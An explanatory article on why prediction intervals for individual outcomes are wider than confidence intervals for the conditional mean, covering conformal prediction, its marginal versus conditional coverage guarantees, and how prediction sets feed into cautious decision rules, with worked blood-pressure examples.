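# Prediction intervals for individual outcomes and confidence intervals for the conditional mean: why their widths differ and which one a decision needs

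## What a prediction says about the average and about the person

A prediction interval should contain the outcome of one future case with a stated probability, often 95 percent. A confidence interval for the conditional mean should contain the average outcome of all cases with the same recorded characteristics. Standard software computes both from the same fitted model and centres them on the same number, but the prediction interval can be ten or a hundred times wider. A reader who mistakes the confidence interval for the prediction interval will be far too certain about what will happen to a particular person.

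The *outcome*, Y, is what happens to the individual. It may be a number, such as a blood pressure, or a yes-or-no event, such as a relapse. The *features*, X, are the recorded facts about the individual that the model uses, such as age, sex and test results. People with identical features still have different outcomes, and the average outcome among all of them is the *conditional mean*, mu(x). When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the conditional mean is the probability of the event, also called the risk. Nobody observes mu(x) directly, so a model estimates it from a sample of past cases.

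Penn State's lesson *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fits a straight line relating skin cancer mortality to latitude, using data from 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the line gives about 150 deaths per 10 million people. This is the best estimate of the average rate over all places at that latitude, and also the best prediction for any one of them, such as Chambersburg, Pennsylvania. But the prediction for a single place is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 144.6 to 155.6, while the 95 percent prediction interval for a single place runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide.

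*Coverage* is the probability that an interval contains its target. A confidence interval's target is the fixed number mu(x). Each new sample would give a different interval, and 95 percent of such intervals would contain mu(x). As Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) points out, this gives no information about how often future values of Y will fall inside the interval. *Conformal prediction*, a tutorial for the marginaleffects statistics package, illustrates this with a simulation. Each run draws 25 outcomes from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the mean, and checks it against 25 fresh outcomes. Over 1,000 runs, the intervals contained the true mean 88 percent of the time but only 25 percent of the fresh outcomes. This is expected, because 25 outcomes are enough to estimate the mean to within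 about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and only about a quarter of a normal population lies that close to its mean.

The 95 percent coverage of a prediction interval is an average over many repetitions, each of which draws a new sample, refits the model, and predicts for a new individual. Someone who fits a model once and keeps using it will therefore see coverage a little above or below 95 percent. Only a larger original sample brings coverage closer to 95 percent, however many people the model is used for.

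### Two parts of the error

The gap between what happens to a person and what the model predicted splits into two pieces:

Y − estimate = (Y − mu(x)) + (mu(x) − estimate)

The first bracket is *outcome noise*, the distance between this person's outcome and the average for people with the same features. The second is *estimation error*, the distance between that average and the model's estimate of it. Machine-learning researchers usually use the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the outcome itself and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the best model, so the two pairs of terms correspond closely.

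The expected squared error of any fixed guess equals the variance of Y (the square of its standard deviation) plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2016) derive this standard result in a few lines. Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because outcomes above and below the mean balance out. The best guess by this measure is therefore the mean, and its expected squared error is still the whole variance of Y.

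More data shrink the estimation error but not the variance of Y given x, which is a property of the population and doesn't depend on the sample. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting that shows the same distinction for yes-or-no events. A forecaster who has seen thousands of similar days may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent and still have no idea whether it will rain. Another forecaster may put the chance at 20 percent based on few records and be unsure of that figure. Longer records would help the second forecaster a good deal but would hardly help the first.

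### The two widths

Suppose a sample holds n individuals who all have the features x, and that their outcomes have standard deviation sigma around mu(x). The natural estimate of mu(x) is the sample average. High and low values partly cancel in an average, so it varies less than a single outcome does: its variance is sigma²/n and its standard deviation sigma/√n. A bell curve has 95 percent of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which gives the interval for the mean:

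estimate ± 1.96 × sigma / √n

A new individual's distance from the estimate contains both pieces of the error. The new outcome is independent of the old sample, so the variances add, to sigma² + sigma²/n. The interval for the new outcome is then:

estimate ± 1.96 × sigma × √(1 + 1/n)

The prediction interval is √(n + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, or very nearly √n times. Sigma cancels, so the ratio is the same whether outcomes vary a little or a lot. The skin cancer intervals fit this, since the data cover 49 states and the prediction interval is about 7 times as wide.

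These formulas treat sigma as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it, and in small samples replaces 1.96 with a somewhat larger multiplier. Penn State warns that the prediction interval depends strongly on normally distributed outcomes, whereas the interval for the mean remains reliable in large samples even when outcomes are far from normal. This is because averages tend towards a normal distribution even if single outcomes do not. Conformal prediction avoids the normality assumption by setting the interval's width from the errors a model makes on held-out cases.

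An invented example will serve from here on. Patients with a certain set of features have a mean systolic blood pressure of 135 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), with a standard deviation of 12, and the distribution is bell-shaped. The intervals depend on how many such patients the sample contains:

| Patients in the sample | 95% margin for the mean | 95% margin for one new patient | Ratio | New patients who fall inside the interval for the mean |
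|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 4.7 | ± 24.0 | 5 | 30% |
| 400 | ± 1.2 | ± 23.5 | 20 | 8% |
| 40,000 | ± 0.12 | ± 23.5 | 200 | 0.8% |

With 400 patients, a doctor can say that the average lies between about 133.8 and 136.2, and that the next patient will probably have a pressure between 111.5 and 158.5. A sample a hundred times larger makes the interval for the average a tenth as wide, but it barely narrows the interval for the next patient because its margin cannot fall below 1.96 × 12, or 23.5. The last column shows that as the study grows, the interval for the average becomes a worse description of where individual patients are.

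In large real datasets, too, the interval for an individual is much wider than the interval for the mean. The marginaleffects tutorial fits a model of military rank to data on 50,000 service members, using only gender and race as predictors. For one typical combination of gender and race, the 90 percent interval for the mean rank runs from 6.13 to 6.17, and the interval for one person's rank runs from 3.29 to 9.01.

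### When the estimation error is larger

Few samples contain 400 people with identical features. A regression instead assumes a formula that relates the means of different kinds of people, and it estimates every coefficient from the same n rows. Other notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) show that the fitted values in a linear regression with p features have p + 1 degrees of freedom, so their average variance over the sample is sigma²(p + 1)/n instead of sigma²/n. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives the equivalent textbook bound, sigma² times the number of features divided by n. The ratio of the prediction interval's width to the confidence interval's width therefore drops from about √n to about √(n/(p + 1)).

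The ratio can drop steeply. Suppose that the 400 blood-pressure patients have varied features, that the model uses 39 of them, and that sigma is still 12. The typical margin for the mean rises from 1.2 to about 7.4, while the margin for one patient rises only slightly, to 24.7. The ratio is then 3.3, down from 20. It also varies from person to person, because a fitted line is least certain at the edges of the data. In the skin cancer example, at 28 degrees north, far from the average latitude of the states, the interval for the mean is 29.9 wide and the interval for a single place is 82.5 wide, a ratio below 3. Methods that assume no formula and instead average over the nearest cases have few rows near any given x, so their effective sample is much smaller than n. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to ease this difficulty. Bounding mu(x) is harder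 still with no assumption about how it varies.

Adding rows reduces estimation error when the model can represent mu(x) and future patients come from the population that supplied the sample, but it does not remove every kind of error. To measure what happens when these conditions fail, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained thousands of models of ovarian cancer risk, mainly on synthetic patients generated from real records, and applied them all to the same 100 real patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95 percent of a patient's risk estimates spanned an average of 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span at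 10,000 was 0.39. A confidence interval computed from one model and one dataset reflects only the variation due to sampling. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard measure classifies all of the uncertainty as ignorance, although no amount of training data reduces it.

### Noise depends on what someone recorded

Sigma, the "noise", measures the spread among people whom the recorded features fail to tell apart, so it depends on which features are recorded and is not a fixed property of the patient. Suppose a new test divides the patients in the example into two halves, one with a mean pressure of 127 and the other with a mean of 143. The difference between the halves accounts for 64 of the original variance of 144, leaving a variance of 80 within each half, or a standard deviation of about 8.9. With 200 of the 400 patients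 in each half, the margin for one new patient falls from 23.5 to about 17.6. Adding more patients without the test could not have reduced it that far. The margin for the mean stays at about 1.2 because each half varies less than the whole but has fewer people in it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this trade-off in prediction generally. Adding a feature can separate overlapping groups, which lowers outcome noise, but it also makes the model harder to fit, which raises estimation error until more data arrive. They conclude that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen features and models. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds at once, adds that a new feature lowers outcome noise on average but may raise it in individual cases. Its example is a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at 10 million dollars. From those facts alone, a sale looks almost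 impossible, so the outcome is nearly certain. Learning that the apartment is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance of a sale towards one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

The conditional mean changes along with the noise. A patient who belonged to a group averaging 135 now belongs to one averaging 143, though nothing about the patient has changed. Barreñada and colleagues call this the reference class problem: a person belongs to many groups, each with its own risk, so a model's "individual" risk is always the risk of the group that its features define. An interval for the mean also describes that group, however narrow the interval is.

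Sui and colleagues show both intervals for 442 diabetes patients, using 10 features per patient to predict disease progression after a year. The prediction intervals are wide for every patient, while the intervals for the conditional mean are much narrower. Two patients can therefore differ clearly in expected progression even though their ranges of possible outcomes overlap heavily. People disagree about what a doctor should consider when choosing a treatment. One view favours the range of outcomes. *pintervals* (2026), which presents software for computing such ranges, argues that decision makers must know how much uncertainty surrounds the most likely outcome. Another view favours using calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies, and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) supports this view by noting that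 a prediction set does not measure how credible each of its members is. Sui and colleagues hold a third view, that the doctor needs the patient's estimated risk and an interval for the error in that estimate.

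## How conformal prediction covers an outcome, and for whom

Conformal prediction sets the margin for a new person from a model's errors on held-out cases, so it doesn't need the bell curve or known standard deviation assumed in the blood-pressure example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. Its guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds for any distribution of the data. But it holds on average over people, and for some of them the chance that the interval contains their outcome may be much lower than the stated figure.

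### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, fits the model only once.

1. Divide the past cases at random into two parts and fit any model to the first part.
2. Predict the outcome of every case in the second part, and record the absolute error, which is the distance between the outcome and the prediction.
3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest. If alpha is the share of misses that the user will accept, take the error in position k = ⌈(1 − alpha)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
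4. For a new person, report the model's prediction plus and minus q.

Suppose a hospital fits a model of systolic blood pressure and leaves 19 patients out of the fitting. It wants 90 percent intervals, so alpha is 0.1 and k is 0.9 × 20, or 18. The five largest of the 19 errors are 15.3, 16.8, 18.5, 20.4 and 27.1 mmHg, so the 18th smallest is 20.4. A new patient with a predicted pressure of 135 gets an interval from 114.6 to 155.4.

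The errors have to come from patients the model has not seen. A model fits the quirks of its training data, so its errors there are too small, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals built from them can fall far short of their stated coverage. Full conformal prediction, the older version, avoids this problem without setting data aside. For each candidate value of the new patient's outcome, it adds the patient to the data with that value, refits the model, and keeps the value unless the patient's error is among the largest. This makes fuller use of the data, but refitting a large model for every candidate value is rarely practical.

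### Why the guarantee holds

If the new patient's outcome were already known, there would be 20 errors instead of 19. The same model produced all 20 predictions and trained on none of these patients. If the 20 patients are also *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, then the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Each rank has probability 1/20, leaving ties aside. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

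The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the other 19. That happens when the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90 percent. For any n, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − alpha. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general proof in a few lines. Ties can only raise the coverage. Lei and colleagues showed that, without ties, full conformal coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). The same limit applies to split conformal with n held-out cases.

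The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new patient also takes a place in the ranking. Without it, an analyst with 19 held-out errors would calculate 90 percent of 19, which is 17.1, and rounding that to the 17th error would give only 85 percent coverage. When k exceeds n, no held-out error is large enough, so the interval must be infinite. A finite 90 percent interval therefore needs at least 9 held-out cases, and a finite 95 percent interval needs at least 19.

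The proof assumes only exchangeability, so the guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and whatever the shape of the errors. But an analyst can break exchangeability by accident. In an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the analyst compares two models on the held-out cases and keeps the one with the smaller errors. The guarantee then no longer applies, because choosing this way favors a model whose errors happened to be small on those cases.

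### What the 90 percent averages over

The model is fixed in this argument. The 19 held-out patients are random, and so are the new patient's features and outcome. The 90 percent coverage is an average over all of these.

As with the earlier prediction intervals, a hospital that calibrates once and keeps using the same q will have long-run coverage above or below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage for independent draws without ties. With 19 errors and alpha at 0.1, it is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The hospital therefore has about a 20 percent chance of coverage below 85 percent and about an 8 percent chance of coverage below 80 percent.

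*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for real images. The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures of nine types of colon tissue, then calibrated it many times on small sets of held-out pictures, with a coverage target of 90 percent. With 10 pictures per set, 19 percent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 percent, close to the 20 percent that the Beta formula predicts. With 200 pictures, almost none did. Kladny and colleagues worry that clinicians will take "valid for any sample size" to mean that they can calibrate on a handful of patients, which would be a mistake on these figures.

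Holding out more cases makes it fairly easy to avoid low coverage from an unlucky calibration set. The standard deviation of coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is below one percentage point at 1,000 held-out cases. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that split conformal prediction controls coverage for a given calibration set without any change to the method. An analyst who wants more assurance can aim for a higher coverage level, though very small samples leave little room for this. With 19 held-out cases, even using the largest error to set the interval leaves a 13.5 percent chance that coverage is below 90 percent. Bringing that chance under 5 percent takes 29 cases.

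### What sets the width

Each held-out error contains outcome noise and the model's estimation error, so both affect q. In the blood-pressure example, the noise has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. Suppose the model's estimates typically miss the true means by 5 mmHg, with misses that are bell-shaped and unrelated to the noise. The held-out errors then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²), or 13, and with many held-out patients the 95 percent margin is 25.5, compared with 23.5 from noise alone. Cutting the typical miss from 5 to 1 reduces the margin to 23.6. Lei and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric noise, in which the extra width is at most proportional to the average squared estimation error, so small estimation errors add very little width.

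Conformal prediction produces wide intervals when a model's errors are large. A model that predicted a blood pressure of zero for every patient would get intervals from about −155 to 155. These would contain 95 percent of patients' pressures, as the theorem guarantees, but would be useless. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence that a model is good, and the width has to be judged as well.

A small calibration set makes the interval's width unreliable. With perfect estimates of the mean, the ideal 90 percent margin in the example is 19.7. With 19 held-out patients, the conformal margin ranges from about 14.5 to 28 in the middle 90 percent of samples. With 999, it ranges from about 19 to 21.

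Lei and colleagues find the lowest width that any method could reach by imagining a forecaster who knows mu(x) and the noise distribution exactly. They assume that the noise has the same distribution for everyone, is symmetric, and becomes no more likely further from zero. The best 95 percent interval in the blood-pressure example is then mu(x) ± 23.5. Moving an interval of that length off centre makes it contain fewer outcomes, because the bell curve is highest in the middle. Narrowing some patients' intervals and widening others' while keeping the average width the same also reduces coverage, because the narrower intervals lose outcomes where the curve is high and the wider ones gain outcomes where it is low. So even a forecaster who knows the average exactly has to report a range 47 mmHg wide for an individual. Lei and colleagues also show that conformal intervals approach this ideal as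 the model's estimates approach mu(x).

The spread of real errors usually differs from person to person, but the basic procedure gives everyone the same q. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming a constant spread.

### One width for two kinds of patient

Suppose that outcomes are normally distributed around their predicted values, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of a population and 3 for the other half. Suppose also that each prediction equals the true conditional mean and that the calibration set is very large. Split conformal prediction at 90 percent then gives everyone an interval that extends about 3.85 on either side of the prediction. These intervals cover almost all outcomes in the first half and 80 percent in the second, for 90 percent overall.

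| Intervals | Margin, steady half | Margin, variable half | Coverage, steady half | Coverage, variable half | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width for all | 3.85 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | 3.85 |
| 90% in each half | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90% | 90% | 3.29 |
| Narrowest on average, 90% overall | 2.04 | 4.22 | 96% | 84% | 3.13 |

Separate intervals fix the imbalance and are also narrower on average. Ranking methods by overall coverage and average width would favor the one in the last row, even though it covers the variable half of patients less often than the target rate. This happens because covering an extra steady patient adds less width than covering an extra variable one.

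Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal coverage*, which is coverage averaged over everyone the model may be used on. *Conditional coverage* holds separately for people with each given set of features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95 percent marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right more often for older patients. A group that makes up a share p of the population must have coverage of at least 1 − alpha/p, where alpha is the share of wrong ranges allowed overall. At a 95 percent target, a group of 5 percent could have no coverage at all, but a group of 10 percent must have at least 50 percent coverage, and half the population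 must have at least 90 percent.

The centre of a 90 percent conformal interval depends on the patient's features, and in some variants the width does too, but the 90 percent coverage holds only across the population of patients. *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* (2020) lists this as a limitation of its own intervals for the effect of a treatment on an individual patient. It contrasts them with the classical intervals of linear regression, which have conditional coverage when the linear model and its assumptions are correct. A doctor using a conformal interval can accurately say, "This method is right for 90 percent of the patients we see," but population-level coverage alone does not justify telling a patient, "You have a 90 percent chance of falling in this range."

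Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, reply to the objection that marginal coverage is only an average by noting that root mean squared error, the usual score for predictions, is also an average. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a patient may be given a prediction interval as a description of their own prospects, and no one uses root mean squared error that way.

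### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every set of features

Vovk's 2012 paper and Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) are the sources of the basic negative result on conditional coverage, which Barber and colleagues restate. Suppose a method has at least 1 − alpha conditional coverage at almost every x, for every distribution and at a finite sample size. Then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. This applies to features measured on a continuous scale, where no two patients share exactly the same values.

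Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with a planted case. The proof starts with any features x and any outcome, even an absurd one such as a blood pressure of 900. It then alters the population so that one case in a million has exactly the features x and a pressure of 900. In the altered population, everyone with exactly those features has a pressure of 900, so a method that guarantees 90 percent coverage at every x must include 900 in its interval at x at least 90 percent of the time. But a sample of 400 has at most a 0.04 percent chance of containing a planted case, and a sample without one looks the same as a sample from the original population. The method must therefore include 900 at least 89.96 percent of the time in the original population too. Making the planted cases ever rarer raises this figure to 90 percent, and the same argument applies to every other possible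 outcome.

A method that satisfies the condition is no more informative than one that ignores the data and reports every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. By the theorem, the intervals have infinite expected width even when the true distribution is perfectly smooth, so a method cannot satisfy the condition by giving wide intervals only when the data come from a pathological distribution. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives limits of this kind differently, by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger class of distributions.

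Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker condition, 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a share delta of the population, so that only smaller groups could be left with bad intervals. A crude way to achieve this is to run an ordinary conformal method at a marginal level of 1 − alpha × delta. With delta at 10 percent, that means 99.5 percent intervals for everyone. Even if the 0.5 percent of patients who fall outside their intervals all belong to one group of 10 percent, that group still has 95 percent coverage. The paper's main theorem shows that, when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better than this. In the blood-pressure example, the margin would have to rise from 23.5 to 33.7 to protect every group of 10 percent, and to about 41.8 to protect every group of 1 percent.

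The difficulty is that "every" group includes groups nobody would think of naming, such as an arbitrary scatter of patients who happen to have large errors. Barber and colleagues show that the task becomes possible when the list of groups is simple enough compared with the number of cases. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a given point, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. The stronger form of their negative result, for exchangeable data, applies again when there are more than twice as many features as cases. When the VC dimension is far below the limit set by the sample size, their method produces intervals close to the best of their type.

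These theorems concern guarantees that hold without assumptions. Lei and Candès stress that a method may still come close to conditional coverage in a particular application, and they report that theirs did so reasonably well. If coverage varies smoothly with the features, an analyst can calibrate on similar patients and approach conditional coverage as data accumulate. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a rate for this convergence, which slows quickly as the number of features grows. At the lowest whole-number level of smoothness (s = 1), and ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the error in coverage takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

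Marginal coverage limits how many people can have poor conditional coverage, but it doesn't show which people do. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives such limits without assumptions about the distribution. The simplest uses Markov's inequality. If the average chance of a miss is 10 percent, at most a third of people can have a miss chance of 30 percent or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. A tighter limit, from Cantelli's inequality, uses the variance of coverage across people, which Colombo bounds from data. In the example with two halves, coverage has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the limit drops from a third to a fifth.

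### Widths that follow the noise

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method in which the model estimates a low and a high percentile of the outcome for each set of features, such as the 5th and the 95th, instead of the mean. The gap between them is already wider where outcomes vary more. For each held-out case, the analyst then records as the error how far the outcome lies outside its estimated range, counting it as negative if the outcome lies inside. The error in position k becomes the correction, which moves both ends of everyone's range outwards, or inwards if it is negative. The rank argument applies to these errors as it did to the old ones, so marginal coverage holds even if the estimated percentiles are poor.

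How evenly the method covers people depends on the percentile model. In the example with two halves, a perfect model gives margins of 1.64 and 4.93, and the correction is close to zero. A model that does not distinguish the halves gives everyone the same range, and the correction brings the common margin back to 3.85. If a model captures only part of the difference and estimates margins of 2 and 4, the correction adds 0.14 to each. Coverage is then about 97 percent in the steady half and 83 percent in the variable half. A simpler related method divides each error by an estimate of the local spread before ranking the errors, so how evenly it covers people depends on that estimate.

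### Coverage by group

If the analyst can name the groups that matter, the guarantee can be exact for each group. The simplest method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calibrate each group separately, using only its own members' held-out errors. Within a group, the new person is exchangeable with the other members, so the same proof applies. Nineteen held-out patients from each half of the example population would be enough for 90 percent coverage in each half, averaged over calibration sets.

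Mondrian intervals can cover too few outcomes when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited interval predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease. When calibration was done separately within each fold (one part of the divided data), the Mondrian method gave too little coverage in 71 percent of high-risk subgroups, against 44 percent for the M-CP baseline. In one rare subgroup, its intervals shrank to a fifth of the reference width and missed the patients' outcomes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets, because coverage from a single small set can fall well below that average. Splitting patients by age, sex, diagnosis and genotype at once quickly produces small groups.

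Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle groups that overlap, so that the analyst need not form every combination. They start from an equivalent definition of conditional coverage. Score each person 1 if the interval contains their outcome and 0 if not, and subtract the target of 1 − alpha. Conditional coverage means that this difference averages to zero after multiplication by any function f of the features:

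E[ f(X) × (covered − (1 − alpha)) ] = 0 for every f

The equation gives marginal coverage when f is 1 for everyone, and coverage among women when f is 1 for women and 0 for men. The theorems above show that it cannot hold for every f, but the analyst can choose a limited class of functions and make it hold for all of them. The method replaces the single q with a threshold that varies with the features, and calibrates it against the chosen class.

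For a finite list of groups, a randomized version has exactly the target coverage in each group. Without randomization, coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by no more than the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration cases. With a 90 percent target, 10 groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up a fifth of the population, coverage in that group lies between 90 and 95 percent. The earlier method of Barber and colleagues also allowed groups to overlap, but it gave each person the largest threshold of any group they belonged to, and Gibbs and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as potentially very wide. They also show that plain quantile regression on group membership can cover much less than its target, even in samples that many analysts would consider large.

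Work since then has mostly extended this approach. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives bounds on the coverage errors that hold with high probability at a finite sample size, provided the conditions don't single people out too narrowly. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) simulated four overlapping groups with complicated boundaries. Its method and that of Gibbs and colleagues both had accurate coverage in each group, while split conformal prediction did worse. In the Alzheimer's audit, the method of Gibbs and colleagues also corrected coverage in the subgroups, and the audit's own procedure did as well with intervals up to 35 percent narrower.

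None of this guarantees coverage for a group that nobody listed, but an analyst can check for poor coverage afterwards. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) supplies software that measures how far a method's coverage is from ideal conditional coverage.

### When new patients differ from old ones

The rank argument fails when the new person is not exchangeable with the held-out cases. The mildest case is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of features changes but people with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes. Suppose a clinic calibrates a single margin on the population with two equal halves, then opens a branch where 90 percent of patients belong to the variable half. The margin is still 3.85, but coverage at the branch is only 82 percent. Separate margins for the two halves would have kept coverage at 90 percent whatever the mix.

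Gibbs and colleagues generalize this connection. The function f in their equation can reweight the old population to match a new one, so their method keeps its coverage under every shift in the chosen class. Earlier methods handled a single shift, which the analyst had to know in advance or estimate from the new patients' features.

A shift can also come from how people use the predictions. Gibbs and colleagues mention a model that predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. If a chemist looks only at the most promising compounds, the guarantee does not apply to that group, and coverage within it may be well below the stated level.

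The problem is worse when outcomes change for people with the same features. If a new device reads 10 mmHg too high, patients with a true mean of 135 now average 145, and their old 95 percent interval contains only about 87 percent of readings. Reweighting the old patients cannot correct this, because none of the old outcomes reflect the new device. The differences between hospitals and measurements that Barreñada and colleagues studied suggest that such changes are a realistic possibility in medicine.

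The remedy is to collect outcomes from the new population and recalculate q. The model does not need retraining, because the proof requires only that the new patient be exchangeable with the calibration cases, not the training cases. If the model fits the new population poorly, the intervals will be wider. Kladny and colleagues consider frequent recalibration infeasible in clinical practice, but recalibrating once at each new site, with a few hundred patients, is much less demanding.

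## The case for acting on the range of outcomes

Some researchers hold that a decision about one person should rest on the range of outcomes that person may face. A hospital that makes the same choice for ten thousand patients can offset bad results with good ones, but a patient who has a stroke gains nothing from the patients who did not. Some bad outcomes are also permanent, so no later decision can make up for them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) starts from medical cases in which a doctor may prefer a conservative treatment because the results of the alternative vary widely. In forensic psychology, Hart, Michie and Cooke went further, concluding from wide individual ranges that violence risk scores are of little use for judging one offender.

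Another reason to act on the range of outcomes is that the model may be wrong. Minimising expected loss requires probabilities, and an error in them can reverse the choice. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) gives the example of a barrier that costs a tenth of the storm damage it would prevent, so it is worth using when the chance of a storm exceeds 10 percent. If a model puts the chance at 15 percent when it is really 5 percent, the owner pays 10 percent of that damage to avoid an expected loss of 5 percent. A conformal set keeps its coverage even if the model is poor, as long as exchangeability holds, and a decision rule that needs only the set and its coverage has the same protection.

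### The utility a person can count on

Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y, with higher numbers better. A cautious person may want to know what utility each action will deliver with high probability, accepting a small probability alpha of falling short. The *value-at-risk* of an action, a term from finance, is the highest level that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − alpha:

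V(a) = the largest v for which P(u(a, Y) ≥ v | X = x) ≥ 1 − alpha

Suppose an operation has utility 10 for 90 percent of patients and 0 for the rest, while physiotherapy has utility 6 for everyone. The operation has the higher average utility, 9 compared with 6. But its value-at-risk with alpha at 5 percent is 0, because it fails for 10 percent of patients, so a patient who decides by value-at-risk chooses physiotherapy.

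The *max-min rule* selects the action whose lowest utility over the outcomes in a prediction set is highest. If the set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − alpha, the chosen action delivers at least that lowest utility with at least the same probability, since its utility can fall short only when the outcome lies outside the set.

A set discards the probabilities of the outcomes in it, and the rule then prepares for the worst of them. Kiyani and colleagues proved that someone who cares about value-at-risk still loses nothing by following the rule, provided that the set suits the decision. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof for a single case with known outcome probabilities. The proof starts with a fixed action a and every set with coverage of at least 1 − alpha.

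1. No such set promises more than V(a). If the lowest utility of a within the set is m, then a delivers at least m with probability at least 1 − alpha. V(a) is the largest number with that property, so m cannot exceed it.
2. One such set promises V(a) in full. Collect every outcome y for which u(a, y) ≥ V(a). By the definition of V(a), these outcomes have a total probability of at least 1 − alpha, and the lowest utility among them is at least V(a).

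V(a) is therefore the best worst case for action a across these sets. Searching over actions and sets together gives the action with the highest value-at-risk, and the max-min rule, applied to the set found by that search, picks the same action.

The condition that the set suit the decision matters in practice, as the blood-pressure example shows. Let Y be a patient's pressure without treatment, and suppose that a harm of size H occurs if Y passes 160. Treatment prevents the harm but carries a loss of 1. About 1.9 percent of patients with these features pass 160 if untreated. With alpha at 2 percent, value-at-risk favours no treatment, because an untreated patient has no loss with probability 98.1 percent. The set from step 2 is every pressure up to 160. The usual 98 percent interval, centred on the mean, runs from 107 to 163. It includes some harmful pressures, so a doctor who applies the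 max-min rule to it treats the patient and incurs an unnecessary loss of 1. Half of the 2 percent probability outside this interval is at very low pressures, which make no difference to the decision. Where each treatment leads to its own outcome, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to one set per treatment.

### One guarantee shared among many patients

With real data, where the outcome probabilities are unknown, Kiyani and colleagues settle for a guarantee that, like marginal coverage, holds on average over patients. A policy gives each patient an action a(x) and a promised utility ν(x). The best policy has the highest average promise, subject to

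P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha

The earlier result also holds here. For any policy that meets the condition, let C(x) contain the outcomes that would keep the promise at x. The marginal coverage of C equals the probability that the promise is kept, and applying the max-min rule to C(x) guarantees at least ν(x). Conversely, applying the max-min rule to any set with enough marginal coverage gives a policy that meets the condition.

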